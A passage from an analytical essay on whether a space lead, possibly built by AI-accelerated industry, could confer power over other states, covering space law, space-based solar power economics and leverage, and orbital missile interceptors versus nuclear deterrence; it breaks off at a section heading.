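Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest measures he modelled, which restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and ability to expand, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improving AI but in only 12% of the runs with it. A lunar industry would be exposed to such measures only while it imported its chips. Sytsma stresses that even an enormous economic lead would not by itself give the leader the power to coerce anyone.

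### What the law allows

The main law here is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, including the United States, China and Russia. Every state is free to explore and use space (Article I), but no state may make any part of it its own by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means" (Article II). A country that landed first on the Moon therefore could not legally annex it, however many machines it had there.

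Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans stationing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, and forbids military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres on them. It doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit or missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, even if they carry nuclear warheads.

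Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. Most lawyers conclude that a company cannot avoid Article II by claiming an asteroid for itself, because a state would have to back the claim.

The treaty does not mention mining. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, while disclaiming any sovereignty over the bodies themselves. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. The comparison fits a company that takes a few tonnes of ice, but not one that uses up a whole asteroid, because owning everything extracted from it then amounts to owning the asteroid. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's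 OSIRIS-REx missions have brought back asteroid samples, and few states objected, though the amounts were tiny.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further. It defines the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, and its members agree to set up an international system to govern mining once mining becomes feasible. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and none is a leading space power.

The United States launched the Artemis Accords with seven partners in 2020. About sixty states had signed by early 2026, but China and Russia had not. The accords are not binding. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and that they will announce safety zones around their operations. Others are meant to coordinate with the operator before coming close. The zones are supposed to be temporary, reasonable in size and consistent with free access.

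A safety zone around a lunar landing site is sensible because rocket exhaust throws dust at high speed and could damage nearby equipment. But on a small ridge with nearly constant sunlight, a few such zones could cover all the valuable land. A state that expanded quickly could keep others away from the best sites for decades without claiming sovereignty over them.

None of these rules limits how much a state may extract, how fast its industry may grow or how much sunlight it may collect. None requires the first state to leave a share for later ones. A lawyer could argue that a swarm of collectors around most of the Sun would be appropriation by "any other means", but no court has considered anything like it, and the treaty does not require states to accept any court's jurisdiction. If one state's collectors shaded another's, the treaty would require the first state to show due regard for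 the other's interests and, at most, to hold consultations.

The treaty also lets any member leave on one year's notice. If a state's industry doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times larger when the state's withdrawal took effect than when it gave notice.

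## Could power beamed from space give its owner leverage over economies on Earth?

A state that controlled most of the sunlight in space would still need a way to use it against governments on Earth. It could sell them electricity until they depended on it, then threaten to cut them off. Space agencies and companies have studied power from orbit for decades, mainly as a source of clean energy, and their figures show that no one is close to being able to make such a threat.

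### From sunlight to the grid

Peter Glaser, an American engineer, proposed space-based solar power in 1968. A satellite turns sunlight into electricity and then into microwaves, which it beams to the ground. A field several kilometres wide, covered with small antennas, turns the microwaves back into electricity. Most designs use geostationary orbit, where a satellite spends less than 1% of its time in the Earth's shadow.

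Each step wastes energy. Rodgers, Gertsen and colleagues (2024), in *Space-Based Solar Power*, a NASA assessment, list the efficiency of each stage for a satellite with 11.5 square kilometres of solar panels:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the panels | – | 15,690 MW |
| Solar cells | 35% | 5,490 MW |
| Adjusting the current | 90% | 4,940 MW |
| Turning it into microwaves | 70% | 3,460 MW |
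| Sending them from the antenna | 90% | 3,110 MW |
| Passing through the air | 98% | 3,050 MW |
| Hitting the receiver | 95% | 2,900 MW |
| Turning microwaves into electricity | 78% | 2,260 MW |
| Adjusting it for the grid | 90% | 2,030 MW |

About 13% of the sunlight's energy reaches the grid. The solar cells lose the most, as they would on a roof, and the later steps lose 63% of the electricity the cells produce.

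Losses on the way to the ground cancel much of the advantage of putting solar panels in orbit. A panel in orbit makes three to five times as much electricity as one on the ground, but only 37% of it arrives, so the panel supplies about 1.1 to 1.9 times as much. Its other advantage is that it works at night and all winter, which is worth most to crowded countries far from the equator.

The wider the transmitter, the less the beam spreads on its way down. For a round transmitter, the rule is

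Dₜ × Dᵣ ≈ 2.44 × λ × d

where Dₜ is the width of the transmitter, Dᵣ the width of the main spot on the ground, λ the wavelength and d the distance. At 5.8 gigahertz, a frequency several design teams have chosen, the wavelength is 5.2 centimetres. From geostationary orbit, the two widths must multiply to about 4.5 million square metres, so a transmitter 1 km wide needs a receiver about 4.5 km wide. Baxter, Ward and White (2026), in *Feasibility of Small-Scale Space Based Solar Power (SBSP) Systems*, a study for the British government, note that such a receiver catches at most 84% of the beam. To reach NASA's 95%, the transmitter would have to send less power from its edges, which widens the spot.

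The rule makes small systems impractical in geostationary orbit. A transmitter 200 metres wide would spread its beam over more than 22 km, however little power it sent. Baxter and colleagues therefore put their small design in elongated orbits between 556 and 7,821 km up. Four satellites, each delivering 31 megawatts and weighing under 100 tonnes, could supply a receiver in Aberdeen 96% of the time. When a satellite isn't needed for Aberdeen, its owner can sell power to receivers in Edmonton and Sapporo.

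### What it would cost

Rodgers and colleagues compared two designs that would each supply two gigawatts from 2050. In one, a swarm of movable mirrors keeps sunlight on the solar cells almost all the time. The other uses five flat-panel satellites, which generate power about 60% of the time. *Study on Cost-Benefit Analysis of Space-Based Solar Power (SBSP) Generation* (White, Sabri and Flytkjaer, 2022), written for the European Space Agency, assessed a British design that would supply 1.44 gigawatts.

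| Design | Conditions | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, mirrors | Main estimate | $610 |
| NASA, mirrors | Several improvements at once | $30 |
| NASA, flat panels | Main estimate | $1,590 |
| NASA, flat panels | Several improvements at once | $80 |
| White and colleagues, first satellite | Investors require a 20% return | €106–206 |
| White and colleagues, first satellite | Investors require a 5% return | €38–69 |
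| Baxter and colleagues, four small satellites | Built in 2030 | £335–595 |
| Baxter and colleagues, four small satellites | Built in 2040 | £87–129 |

NASA's team expects clean power generated on the ground to cost $20 to $50 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Launch makes up 71% of the main cost estimate for the space-based mirror design. The design would need about 2,300 flights, and twelve of every thirteen would carry only fuel for moving the cargo from low orbit to geostationary orbit. Cheaper launches or electric thrusters alone would lower the cost of its power only to about $200 per megawatt-hour. The $30 estimate for the design assumes both, along with hardware that lasts fifteen years, cheaper repair craft and manufacturing costs that fall quickly with experience.

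The European and British figures are lower partly because the designs weigh less per kilowatt. Baxter and colleagues list 0.33 kilowatts per kilogram for NASA's mirrors and 0.67 for a large design by the British company Space Solar, but these are the designers' own claims. Space Solar was a partner in the British study and supplied many of its cost figures.

White and colleagues estimated that space-based solar power would bring Europe a net benefit of €183 billion. That includes €233 billion for avoided carbon dioxide, without which the scheme would lose about €50 billion. The case for it would therefore be weaker if Europe had already replaced fossil fuels with something else.

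*Assess Space-Based Solar Power in European-Scale Power System Decarbonization* (Che, Liu and He, 2025) models the cheapest way to run Europe's grid without net emissions, with NASA's two satellite designs as options. At present costs, the cheapest grid uses no power from space. If the mirror design cost a fourteenth as much to build, as NASA's favourable case implies, it would lower the grid's total cost by 7% to 15%. Between 24 and 27 countries would use it, with a total capacity of 281 to 445 gigawatts. The flat-panel design would still be too expensive to include. Reports that satellites could replace 80% of Europe's wind and solar power depend on that fourteenfold fall in cost.

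### Tests so far

Nobody has beamed useful amounts of power farther than a few kilometres. In 1975 engineers in the Californian desert delivered about 30 kilowatts over 1.5 km by microwave. In 2025 a team working for DARPA delivered more than 800 watts over 8.6 km by laser for thirty seconds. A beam from geostationary orbit would have to travel about four thousand times as far as that laser beam did.

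In 2023 a Caltech satellite sent power from orbit to the ground for the first time, but the receiver could do little more than detect it. Caltech's researchers concluded that the technology could work but was not yet economic, according to Freethink's *NASA lays out the path to space-based solar power*. In 2022 researchers at Xidian University in China, working on a programme called ZhuRi ("Chase the Sun"), sent about two kilowatts across 55 metres.

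Other teams have beamed power from aircraft. Sims's *Researchers beam energy from a moving aircraft to test space solar power* reports that Japan Space Systems sent microwaves to an antenna from a jet 5 km up in late 2024. In November 2025 the American start-up Overview Energy sent infrared laser light to solar panels from a Cessna at the same height. Green Matters' *This Startup Beamed Power from Moving Aircraft to Earth* (2026) says that only a small amount of power arrived. It also calls this the first time anyone had sent power to the ground from a moving platform, but the Japanese test came earlier.

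Infrared light has a far shorter wavelength than microwaves, so by the same beam rule a one-metre lens in geostationary orbit would light a spot less than 100 metres wide. Existing solar farms could serve as receivers. But clouds block infrared, which weakens the case for collecting sunlight in space. Overview plans a test in low orbit in 2028 and hopes to supply more than a gigawatt by the early 2030s. That schedule is very fast, since the company has so far flown only a Cessna.

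Military bases may buy power from space long before national grids do, because fuel for remote bases is expensive. Jewett (2026) reports in *Katalyst to Demo Space-Based Power Beaming for Pentagon Energy Investment Program* that a Pentagon programme chose the company Katalyst in September 2026 to demonstrate beaming power to remote locations. Baxter and colleagues also found evidence that small satellites could supply polar research stations with power for less than it costs now.

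### How large a dependence could be

The world uses about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 3,500 gigawatts on average. Supplying a tenth of that would take about 175 satellites of two gigawatts each. If each weighed as much as NASA's mirror design, they would total about a million tonnes, more than 300 times what the world launched in 2025. Their receivers would cover about 5,000 square kilometres, twice the area of Luxembourg. At Che and colleagues' construction costs, the satellites would total $1.1 trillion in the favourable case and nearly $16 trillion in the main one.

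Selling the electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour would earn the owner about $150 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of world output. That is not enough money to dominate the world, so the owner's power would have to come from threatening to cut off the supply.

That threat depends on who the customers are. If every country bought a tenth of its electricity from space, losing that supply would be painful but manageable for most of them. If the same 175 satellites served only the European Union and Britain, they could supply about as much electricity as those economies now use.

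### Oil in 1973 and gas in 2022

A supplier has leverage when it provides a large share of something its customers can't quickly replace, and it can bear the lost sales longer than they can bear the shortage.

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands. This removed about 7% of the world's oil supply, and the price rose from about $3 to nearly $12 a barrel by January. The American economy shrank by about 3% in the recession that followed, although economists still argue about how much of that was due to oil. Tankers changed their routes, so the countries under embargo had shortages only slightly worse than everyone else's.

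Within weeks, the producers had won statements closer to the Arab position from Japan and the nine members of the European Community, and the United States was working harder for a settlement. But Israel kept most of the land it had taken in 1967, and the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974. Their customers built up stockpiles, used less oil and drilled in Alaska and the North Sea. The share of the world's oil produced by OPEC, the exporters' cartel, fell from about half in 1973 to less than 30% in 1985.

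Russia had a stronger position in gas. It supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, much of it through pipelines that would take years to replace. It cut most of those deliveries during 2022. Gas prices rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to more than €300 in August 2022, and European governments set aside more than €600 billion to protect households and firms.

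But Europe bought about 60% more liquefied gas by ship, cut its gas use by more than a tenth, and kept arming Ukraine. Its economy slowed but did not collapse. By 2023 Russia's share of Europe's gas imports had fallen to about 15%. The gas company Gazprom, which had no pipelines to take the unsold gas to other buyers, lost about $7 billion that year, its first annual loss in more than two decades.

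Russia and the Arab producers both did serious harm, but neither got what they most wanted, and both then lost much of their market. Russia had the larger share of its customers' supply but won fewer concessions, likely in part because Europeans saw giving in as dangerous to their own security. Governments would probably see giving in to a satellite owner's demands the same way, especially if they thought the owner was trying to dominate them.

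### Cutting off a beam

Cutting off power from orbit could do harm much faster than cutting off oil or gas. A country with fuel in storage has weeks or months to adjust, but a grid has to match supply and demand every second. Continental Europe's grid operators keep about three gigawatts of automatic reserve for sudden failures, and switching off 175 satellites would remove more than a hundred times as much. In April 2025 Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation within seconds, and the whole Iberian peninsula lost power. Operators restored nearly all the supply by the next morning because the power stations were still available.

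In the cheapest grids Che and colleagues found, power from space displaces up to 75% of wind and solar capacity and 59% to 78% of battery use, and countries build fewer cables to one another. Planners who wanted the full saving would therefore get rid of much of the equipment they would need if the beams stopped.

The owner of a satellite could also cut off a customer with less loss of revenue than Gazprom, because it could turn the beam towards another country, as the small satellites in the British design switch between Scotland, Canada and Japan. Each receiver in that design takes power from only one satellite at a time, so the owner would need spare receivers elsewhere, but these are simple compared with the satellite.

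The customer has some control because the receiver is on its territory. In many designs, the satellite aims by following a pilot signal from the ground, so the customer can refuse power by switching the signal off, but it can't make the satellite send any. It would also gain little by seizing the receiver, which is worthless without a beam, whereas governments that nationalised foreign oil wells got the oil as well.

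A standard receiver could take power from any satellite that used the same frequency and signal. Competition would then limit what any one supplier could demand, as long as the others had spare capacity. A country could also buy the satellites instead of the electricity and control them itself, though it would have to trust their software. Neither option helps if one state makes all the cheap satellites and refuses to sell them.

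Backup on the ground is more dependable and looks affordable. The European Union has around 200 gigawatts of gas-fired power stations. Keeping them ready would cost €4 billion a year if the rate were €20 per kilowatt. *Space-based solar could deliver 80% of Europe's renewable energy needs* (Jones, 2025) gives €35.9 billion a year as the largest saving in the model of Europe's grid. The Union's gas stores hold about 1,100 terawatt-hours, enough to generate 350 gigawatts for about two months if none of the gas went to heating and there were enough power stations to burn it.

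Ground solar could then replace the lost power, but not in two months at today's pace. The world installs about 600 gigawatts of panels a year, and they produce about 15% of their rated power on average. Replacing 350 gigawatts would therefore take about four years of global installations, plus batteries for the nights. AI and robots could make this much faster. If the panel-making industry had doubled three times, it could replace the lost power in about six months.

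Buying solar panels from a rival also creates a much weaker dependence than buying beamed power, because the buyer can keep using the panels for 25 years or more after relations break down.

### When satellites become cheap

Building satellites on the Moon would avoid the cost of launching them from Earth, the largest cost in NASA's estimate. But even with free launch, power from the mirror design would cost about $180 per megawatt-hour, several times as much as power on the ground. John Bucknell, who founded the space power company Virtus Solis, is more optimistic. He says power from orbit becomes cheaper than nuclear and fossil power once launch costs less than $200 per kilogram, according to Exterra JSC's *Is Space-Based Solar Power Ready for Prime Time?*. His estimate also assumes much cheaper hardware.

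Robots could make the hardware cheap, and power from space might then very quickly become the main source of electricity. Che and colleagues found that it would provide 98% to 99% of Europe's electricity if satellites cost only about three times as much per kilowatt as ground solar panels. However, they kept the cost of everything else fixed, and robots that made satellites cheaply would also make panels and batteries cheaply. Demand for satellites would depend on their cost relative to panels and batteries, and there is no obvious reason for that ratio to fall as far as it does in their model. The strongest case for satellites would then be in places with dark winters and little land, such as Britain, Germany and Japan.

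Beamed power would also be subject to the heat ceiling on Earth. In NASA's mirror design, about 1.5 units of energy enter the atmosphere for each unit delivered, and all of it becomes heat. Solar panels on pale desert sand add about as much heat per unit delivered, so buying power from space would not let customers grow beyond the ceiling.

The owner might not want to sell much electricity. A gigawatt sold at $50 per megawatt-hour earns about $440 million a year. Forethought estimates that companies pay more than $7 billion a year to build and run a gigawatt of computing, so an owner with enough chips would earn far more by using the power in orbit, and would avoid the losses from beaming it down. A self-replicating industry could also use the power to grow. If it doubled every year when using all its power, it would take a little over thirteen months to double if it sent a tenth of that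 power to Earth.

A young space industry would have good reason to sell power because it would need money for imports, but its customers could respond to a cut-off by stopping those imports. A self-sufficient industry could cut off its customers with little harm to itself, but it would no longer need their money. It might still sell power below cost to make other countries dependent, and governments would then have to decide whether the savings were worth the risk.

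Countries are most likely to accept beamed power from a seller they already trust, as most of America's allies trusted GPS. China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and would have little reason to buy electricity from an American satellite. The seller would therefore have the most leverage over friendly states with poor sunlight, and the least over the rivals it would most need to overcome to dominate the Earth.

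## Could interceptors and sensors in orbit neutralise nuclear deterrence?

A nuclear-armed rival can resist coercion by threatening to destroy the leader's cities, which is a stronger defence than spare power stations. The threat holds even if the leader strikes first, provided the rival can still retaliate (a second-strike capability). States secure this capability by keeping missiles in submarines, on mobile trucks, and in hardened silos too numerous to destroy all at once. A few surviving weapons can be enough. Britain, for example, relies on a single submarine at sea at any time.

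A state or firm with a lead in space could try to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation by using satellites to find a rival's weapons and destroying them before launch, or by shooting down missiles in flight with interceptors in orbit. The two methods are complementary, since a successful first strike leaves fewer missiles for the interceptors to stop.

### Why a shield would have to start in orbit

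A long-range missile fired from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes. Its engines lift it into space during the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes. Its warheads then coast for 20 to 30 minutes in the midcourse phase. In the terminal phase, they fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

The midcourse phase gives a defender the most time, and the United States already has midcourse interceptors in Alaska and California. But in a vacuum a balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path, so an attacker can release dozens of decoys or put the warhead inside a balloon. Lamb (2026), in *"Golden Dome" A Scientific and Technical Assessment*, counts 20 tests of the American system in 24 years, about half of which failed. The tests apparently never included complex decoys. In the terminal phase the air strips away light decoys, but an interceptor can protect only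 a small area around itself.

A missile in its boost phase is large and bright and still carries all its warheads and decoys, but it is hard to get an interceptor to it in time. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), by a panel of physicists that Lamb chaired, examined interceptors on ships, drones and aircraft near North Korea. Ships in a narrow strip of sea could protect the American east coast from the country's older liquid-fuelled missiles, but only by firing with no time for a decision. Even fast interceptors on drones could not stop its newer solid-fuelled missiles, which burn out in under three minutes. China's westernmost silo field is some 2,000 km from the sea, far beyond the reach of interceptors on ships. The remaining option is to put interceptors in orbit, where the Outer Space Treaty allows conventional weapons.

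### The absentee ratio

An interceptor in low orbit spends nearly all its time out of reach of any given launch site, so many must be in orbit to keep one within reach. The number needed is called the absentee ratio, and it depends mostly on how far an interceptor can fly before the missile burns out.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate it with a method that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. It divides the area the satellites pass over by the area one interceptor can reach:

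A ≈ 4R² sin L / (vt + r)²

Here R is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), L is the highest latitude the satellites must cover, v is the interceptor's speed, t is the time from its release to the missile's burnout, and r is the radius of the launch area.

China's silo field at Hami has 110 silos within about 25 km of its centre, at 42 degrees north. Its missiles probably burn for about 190 seconds. If the defender needs 30 seconds to detect a launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 160 seconds left and can travel 640 km at 4 km per second. About one satellite in 250 would then be in range, so stopping all 110 missiles would take about 27,000 satellites, assuming one shot at each missile and no misses.

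Because the distance is squared, small changes in time change the ratio a great deal. If the missiles burned for only 100 seconds, the ratio would be nearly 1,200, and the same field would require about 130,000 satellites. Faster interceptors would help, but they need much more fuel. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist David Wright that an interceptor reaching 9.9 km per second would weigh nearly 20 tonnes. In their own calculations, constellations of the fastest interceptors have the fewest satellites but cost the most.

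This method favours the defender. It assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly, and it gives the average number within reach, although the actual number can be lower. The American Physical Society allowed for acceleration and required at least one interceptor within reach of every missile at every moment. It estimated that stopping ten North Korean liquid-fuelled missiles would take about 4,000 interceptors, and stopping ten solid-fuelled ones about 16,000. Allowing 30 seconds to decide whether to fire raises the second figure to 36,000. Even these constellations would not protect Alaska or the northernmost large cities in the other US states.

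Lamb gives a higher figure, about 60,000 interceptors, for protecting all cities in the lower 48 states from ten solid-fuelled missiles launched from about the same area. Having three interceptors ready for each missile would take 180,000. He allows about 75 seconds to detect a launch, work out the missile's path and establish that it is an attack, which leaves the interceptor 45 to 75 seconds to reach the missile. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might burn for only 100 seconds, leaving the interceptor 25 seconds.

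### Brilliant Pebbles

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was meant to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" through several layers of defence, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*. By the end of the 1980s, its main space weapon was Brilliant Pebbles, a small interceptor inside a "life jacket" that supplied power, protection and data. Each interceptor was meant to spot missiles by itself, without a separate fleet of sensor satellites.

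The plan called for 4,600 interceptors. One estimate put each at 34 to 49 kg, and official figures from 1991 imply a cost of $1.4 million each with overheads, or about $3.4 million in today's money. The US government cancelled the programme in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Some of the technology later flew on a probe to the Moon.

Canavan and Teller had argued that the system would pay for itself against the Soviet Union's largest missile, the SS-18. They gave the defence 600 seconds, the time they thought the missile needed to burn out and release all ten of its warheads. But after 595 seconds, the missile would already have released nine of them. Using data from a space rocket based on the SS-18, Stein and colleagues calculate that the missile's engines burned for only 245 to 264 seconds. Even allowing 100 more seconds for it to release most of its warheads, the defence would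 need about three times as many interceptors.

The physicist Richard Garwin pointed out in 1990 that another Soviet missile, the Topol, burned for only about 180 seconds. By the same formula, the defence would need about fourteen times as many interceptors for it as for a missile that gave them 600 seconds. Figures the Russian government later published for a space launcher based on the Topol confirm Garwin's claim, giving a burn time of 186 seconds.

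### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a new national missile defence, soon named Golden Dome, that must include interceptors in orbit. The Pentagon has not published a design, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, worked out a system that would fit the order. In May 2026 the CBO estimated that this system would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

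TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes an estimate for a space layer of 7,800 satellites, 300 to 500 km up, that could engage ten missiles launched almost together. Firing two interceptors at each missile requires 20 within reach, and only about one satellite in 390 is within reach at any moment, so the layer needs 7,800. Each satellite costs $22 million. Thin air at that height drags them down after about five years, so the owner would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year and buy roughly 30,000 over two decades.

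Buying the satellites for Golden Dome would cost $723 billion and operating them $20 billion, together $743 billion of the system's $1.191 trillion cost. Without them the system would cost $448 billion, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds*. Cheaper rockets alone would barely reduce the total, because CBO already assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, far below today's, and launch still made up less than 5% of the cost of the space layer.

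The space layer therefore costs $74 billion for each missile it can stop at once. The American Physical Society estimates that one more long-range missile costs about $20 million, so the defender would spend about 3,700 times as much as the attacker. The Society calculated a ratio of about 1,000 to one, but it used the initial cost of a different constellation. CBO expects that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they already have.

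In April 2026, a month before CBO published its figures, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, dismissed earlier outside estimates, saying "they're not estimating what I'm building". He said outsiders took the cost of older systems and multiplied it. CBO concedes that the lack of public information makes it difficult to compare its figures directly with the Pentagon's $185 billion. The price per satellite is very uncertain. Stein and colleagues use $1.3 million, deliberately the lowest figure they could defend, while a 2025 proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton implies a price of nearly $12 million each, including development.

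But Guetlein's objection is about the price of each satellite, while the number of satellites needed depends on orbits and burn times. Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told Defense One that prototypes cannot show whether the system would scale, because that depends on orbital mechanics. Guetlein treated scale as an open question in April, when he told Congress that the Pentagon would not produce boost-phase interceptors unless they were "affordable and scalable", according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026).

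### Prototypes in America and a test in China

The US Space Force has awarded 20 contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies, including SpaceX, Lockheed Martin and Anduril, and wants to demonstrate a space-based interceptor by 2028. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request listed another $1.39 billion for space-based interceptors, but Aviation Week found that this money would go to a communications network that links satellites. No American company is publicly known to have fired an interceptor from orbit at a missile.

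In late October 2026 a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33, about the size of a large car, apparently fired a projectile at a missile launched from the Earth, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (*China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, The Straits Times). Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit. Reuters had first reported, on 1 December, that the test was of a weapon able to attack another satellite, and ETV Bharat's *Pentagon Says China Recently Tested Space Weapon* (2026) repeats that description. The Pentagon confirmed that China had tested a weapon in space but did not mention a missile.

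The two accounts can both be true, since an interceptor that can hit a missile can probably also hit a satellite. The test also avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is having an interceptor within range when an enemy launches a missile. China controlled both the satellite and the missile, so it could launch the missile just as the satellite came within range. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, said that covering any place on Earth would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors".

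### When satellites become a hundred times cheaper

A shield against China would have to stop far more than ten missiles at once. China has built about 320 silos in three northern fields (110 at Hami, 120 at Yumen and 90 at Hanggin Banner) and has older silos elsewhere. At CBO's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, a shield against 350 missiles fired together would need about 270,000 satellites, roughly sixteen times the number now active in orbit.

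At $22 million each, they would cost $6 trillion. Replacing a fifth of them every year would cost another $1.2 trillion annually, as much as CBO expects its entire smaller system to cost over twenty years.

If AI and robots made the satellites a hundred times cheaper, replacing them would cost about $12 billion a year. The United States has recently spent $10 billion or more a year on missile defence, so a rich country could easily afford that.

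Launch would have to become cheaper too. CBO's figures suggest that each satellite weighs up to about two tonnes, so at $100 per kilogram, launching one would cost around $200,000, nearly the price of the cheaper satellite itself. Replacing 54,000 satellites a year would mean launching more than 100,000 tonnes, over thirty times what the world launched in 2025. That would take about 1,100 Starship flights if each carried 100 tonnes. Factories on the Moon could supply most of that mass, although common propellants such as hydrazine need nitrogen and hydrogen, which are scarce there.

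The estimates of satellites needed per missile differ widely:

| Estimate | Missile | Satellites per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues' method | Chinese, solid-fuelled, about 190 seconds' burn | 250 |
| American Physical Society | North Korean, liquid-fuelled, 289 seconds | 400–550 |
| CBO | Long-range missile, two shots at each | 780 |
| American Physical Society | North Korean, solid-fuelled, about 170 seconds | 1,600–3,600 |
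| Lamb | Solid-fuelled, launched from anywhere | 6,000 |

With the highest figure, 350 missiles would require more than two million satellites.

Multiplying by the number of missiles assumes that they all launch from one place. If the launch sites are far apart, different interceptors are within reach of each, so the same constellation can stop more missiles. Hanggin Banner is about 1,000 km east of Yumen, so most of the interceptors that could cover it could not cover the western fields at Yumen and Hami, and vice versa. But Yumen and Hami are only about 400 km apart and would share many interceptors.

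By Stein and colleagues' method, stopping 320 missiles launched from one place would take about 79,000 satellites. If the missiles were launched together from the three real fields, it would take roughly 41,000. CBO's interceptors have about the same reach, so its figure of 270,000 would also fall by about half. Stein and colleagues' own figures for China are lower because they size the constellation for the densest field alone. That constellation would have too few interceptors in range if Hami and Yumen fired together.

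Spread-out launch sites therefore help the defender, and the attacker can respond by building new silos beside old ones or gathering its missile trucks in one region. It would also want to launch all its missiles at once. The American Physical Society calculates that new interceptors move into place over any region within about 200 seconds, so missiles launched more than 200 seconds apart would face a fresh set each time.

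Making the shield reliable would be harder than building enough interceptors. If it had a 99% chance of stopping each missile, it would have only a 3% chance of stopping all 350. One software fault could also disable every interceptor at once, and nobody could test the system against a real salvo beforehand. A missile hit late in its burn may still drop its warhead somewhere along its path, perhaps on an ally.

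To release interceptors within 15 or 30 seconds, the owner would have to automate the decision, and the system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

### Finding the weapons first

The shield would have far fewer missiles to intercept if most of the rival's missiles were destroyed before launch. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy and sensors have made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. By their estimate, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance by 2017. Countries can therefore no longer rely on hardening alone to protect their silos, which cannot be moved.

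Missile trucks have to stay hidden, and satellites could make that much harder. Radar works at night and through cloud, and enough satellites can watch a region almost continuously, leaving few gaps in which a truck can move. Sensors also scale much better than interceptors, because the number needed rises little if the rival builds more trucks. If a radar satellite can usefully see 1,000 km in every direction, the absentee formula gives about 160 satellites to keep one, on average, in view of every point on Earth. A network as large as Starlink would have nearly 70 satellites in view of any road, though radar takes far more power than relaying messages.

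An attacker who spotted the missile trucks would still have to track every one until impact and steer each warhead to its truck's new position. A missile from a submarine might take fifteen minutes to arrive, and a truck driving at 60 km per hour can be 15 km away by then. AI could help by sorting the images and telling real launchers from ordinary trucks.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in a 2023 book that AI may be at least as useful for deceiving sensors as for interpreting them. A state can build dummy trucks, move real ones through tunnels and keep them under cover when satellites pass. Russia has also developed a truck-mounted laser, Peresvet, to blind satellites that look for its mobile missiles. Its defence minister said in 2019 that the laser was deployed with at least five missile divisions, according to Stein and colleagues.

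Submarines are the hardest targets, and satellites are least useful against them. Radar waves travel only centimetres into seawater, and even blue-green light fades within a few hundred metres. A submarine moving slowly at depth leaves little trace on the surface, so navies mostly find submarines by listening for them.

A very productive industry might solve this by building many underwater drones. If each could hear a submarine 10 km away, covering all the oceans would take more than a million. An economy in an industrial explosion could probably build that many, but it would build them on Earth, and a lead in space would add little beyond relaying their reports. Radio does not travel far underwater, so the drones would have to surface or use cables to report. Rivals could sink them, play false sounds or keep their submarines in defended waters near their own coasts, as Russia does with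 some of its fleet.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani considered these possibilities in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, and concluded that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence soon. They argued that the attacker would need near-certainty about every weapon and that the defender can adapt. This is persuasive for the improvements AI is likely to bring in the next few years. It is less persuasive for a state whose industry has grown a hundredfold while its rivals' has not, because that state could build several independent ways of finding each weapon. Even so, it could not rehearse the attack, and its leaders would risk losing their own cities if they had missed any weapons.

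### A strike and a shield together

If a first strike destroyed nine-tenths of 350 missiles, the shield would face the remaining 35. At CBO's ratio of satellites to missiles, it would need about 27,000 satellites, two and a half times as many as Starlink has. These would cost $600 billion at today's prices, or $6 billion if prices fell a hundredfold. The surviving missiles would probably launch from scattered places over several hours, which would also help the defence. If the shield had a 99% chance of stopping each missile, it would have a 70% chance of stopping all 35.

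On these figures, a combined attack looks possible for a much richer state. This is why a partial shield worries even rivals that could easily overwhelm it in an all-out exchange. But a 30% chance of losing at least one city is still a very large risk. The American Physical Society points out that a defence must be nearly perfect to protect a country decisively, but starts to affect the arms race immediately.

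If the rival's satellites or radars detect incoming missiles, it can also launch its own before they arrive, and the shield then faces close to the full 350. Russia and the United States have long kept this option, and the Pentagon says China is acquiring it. Launching on warning increases the danger of nuclear war by mistake, since leaders would have only minutes to judge whether a warning was real.

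### Ways round the shield

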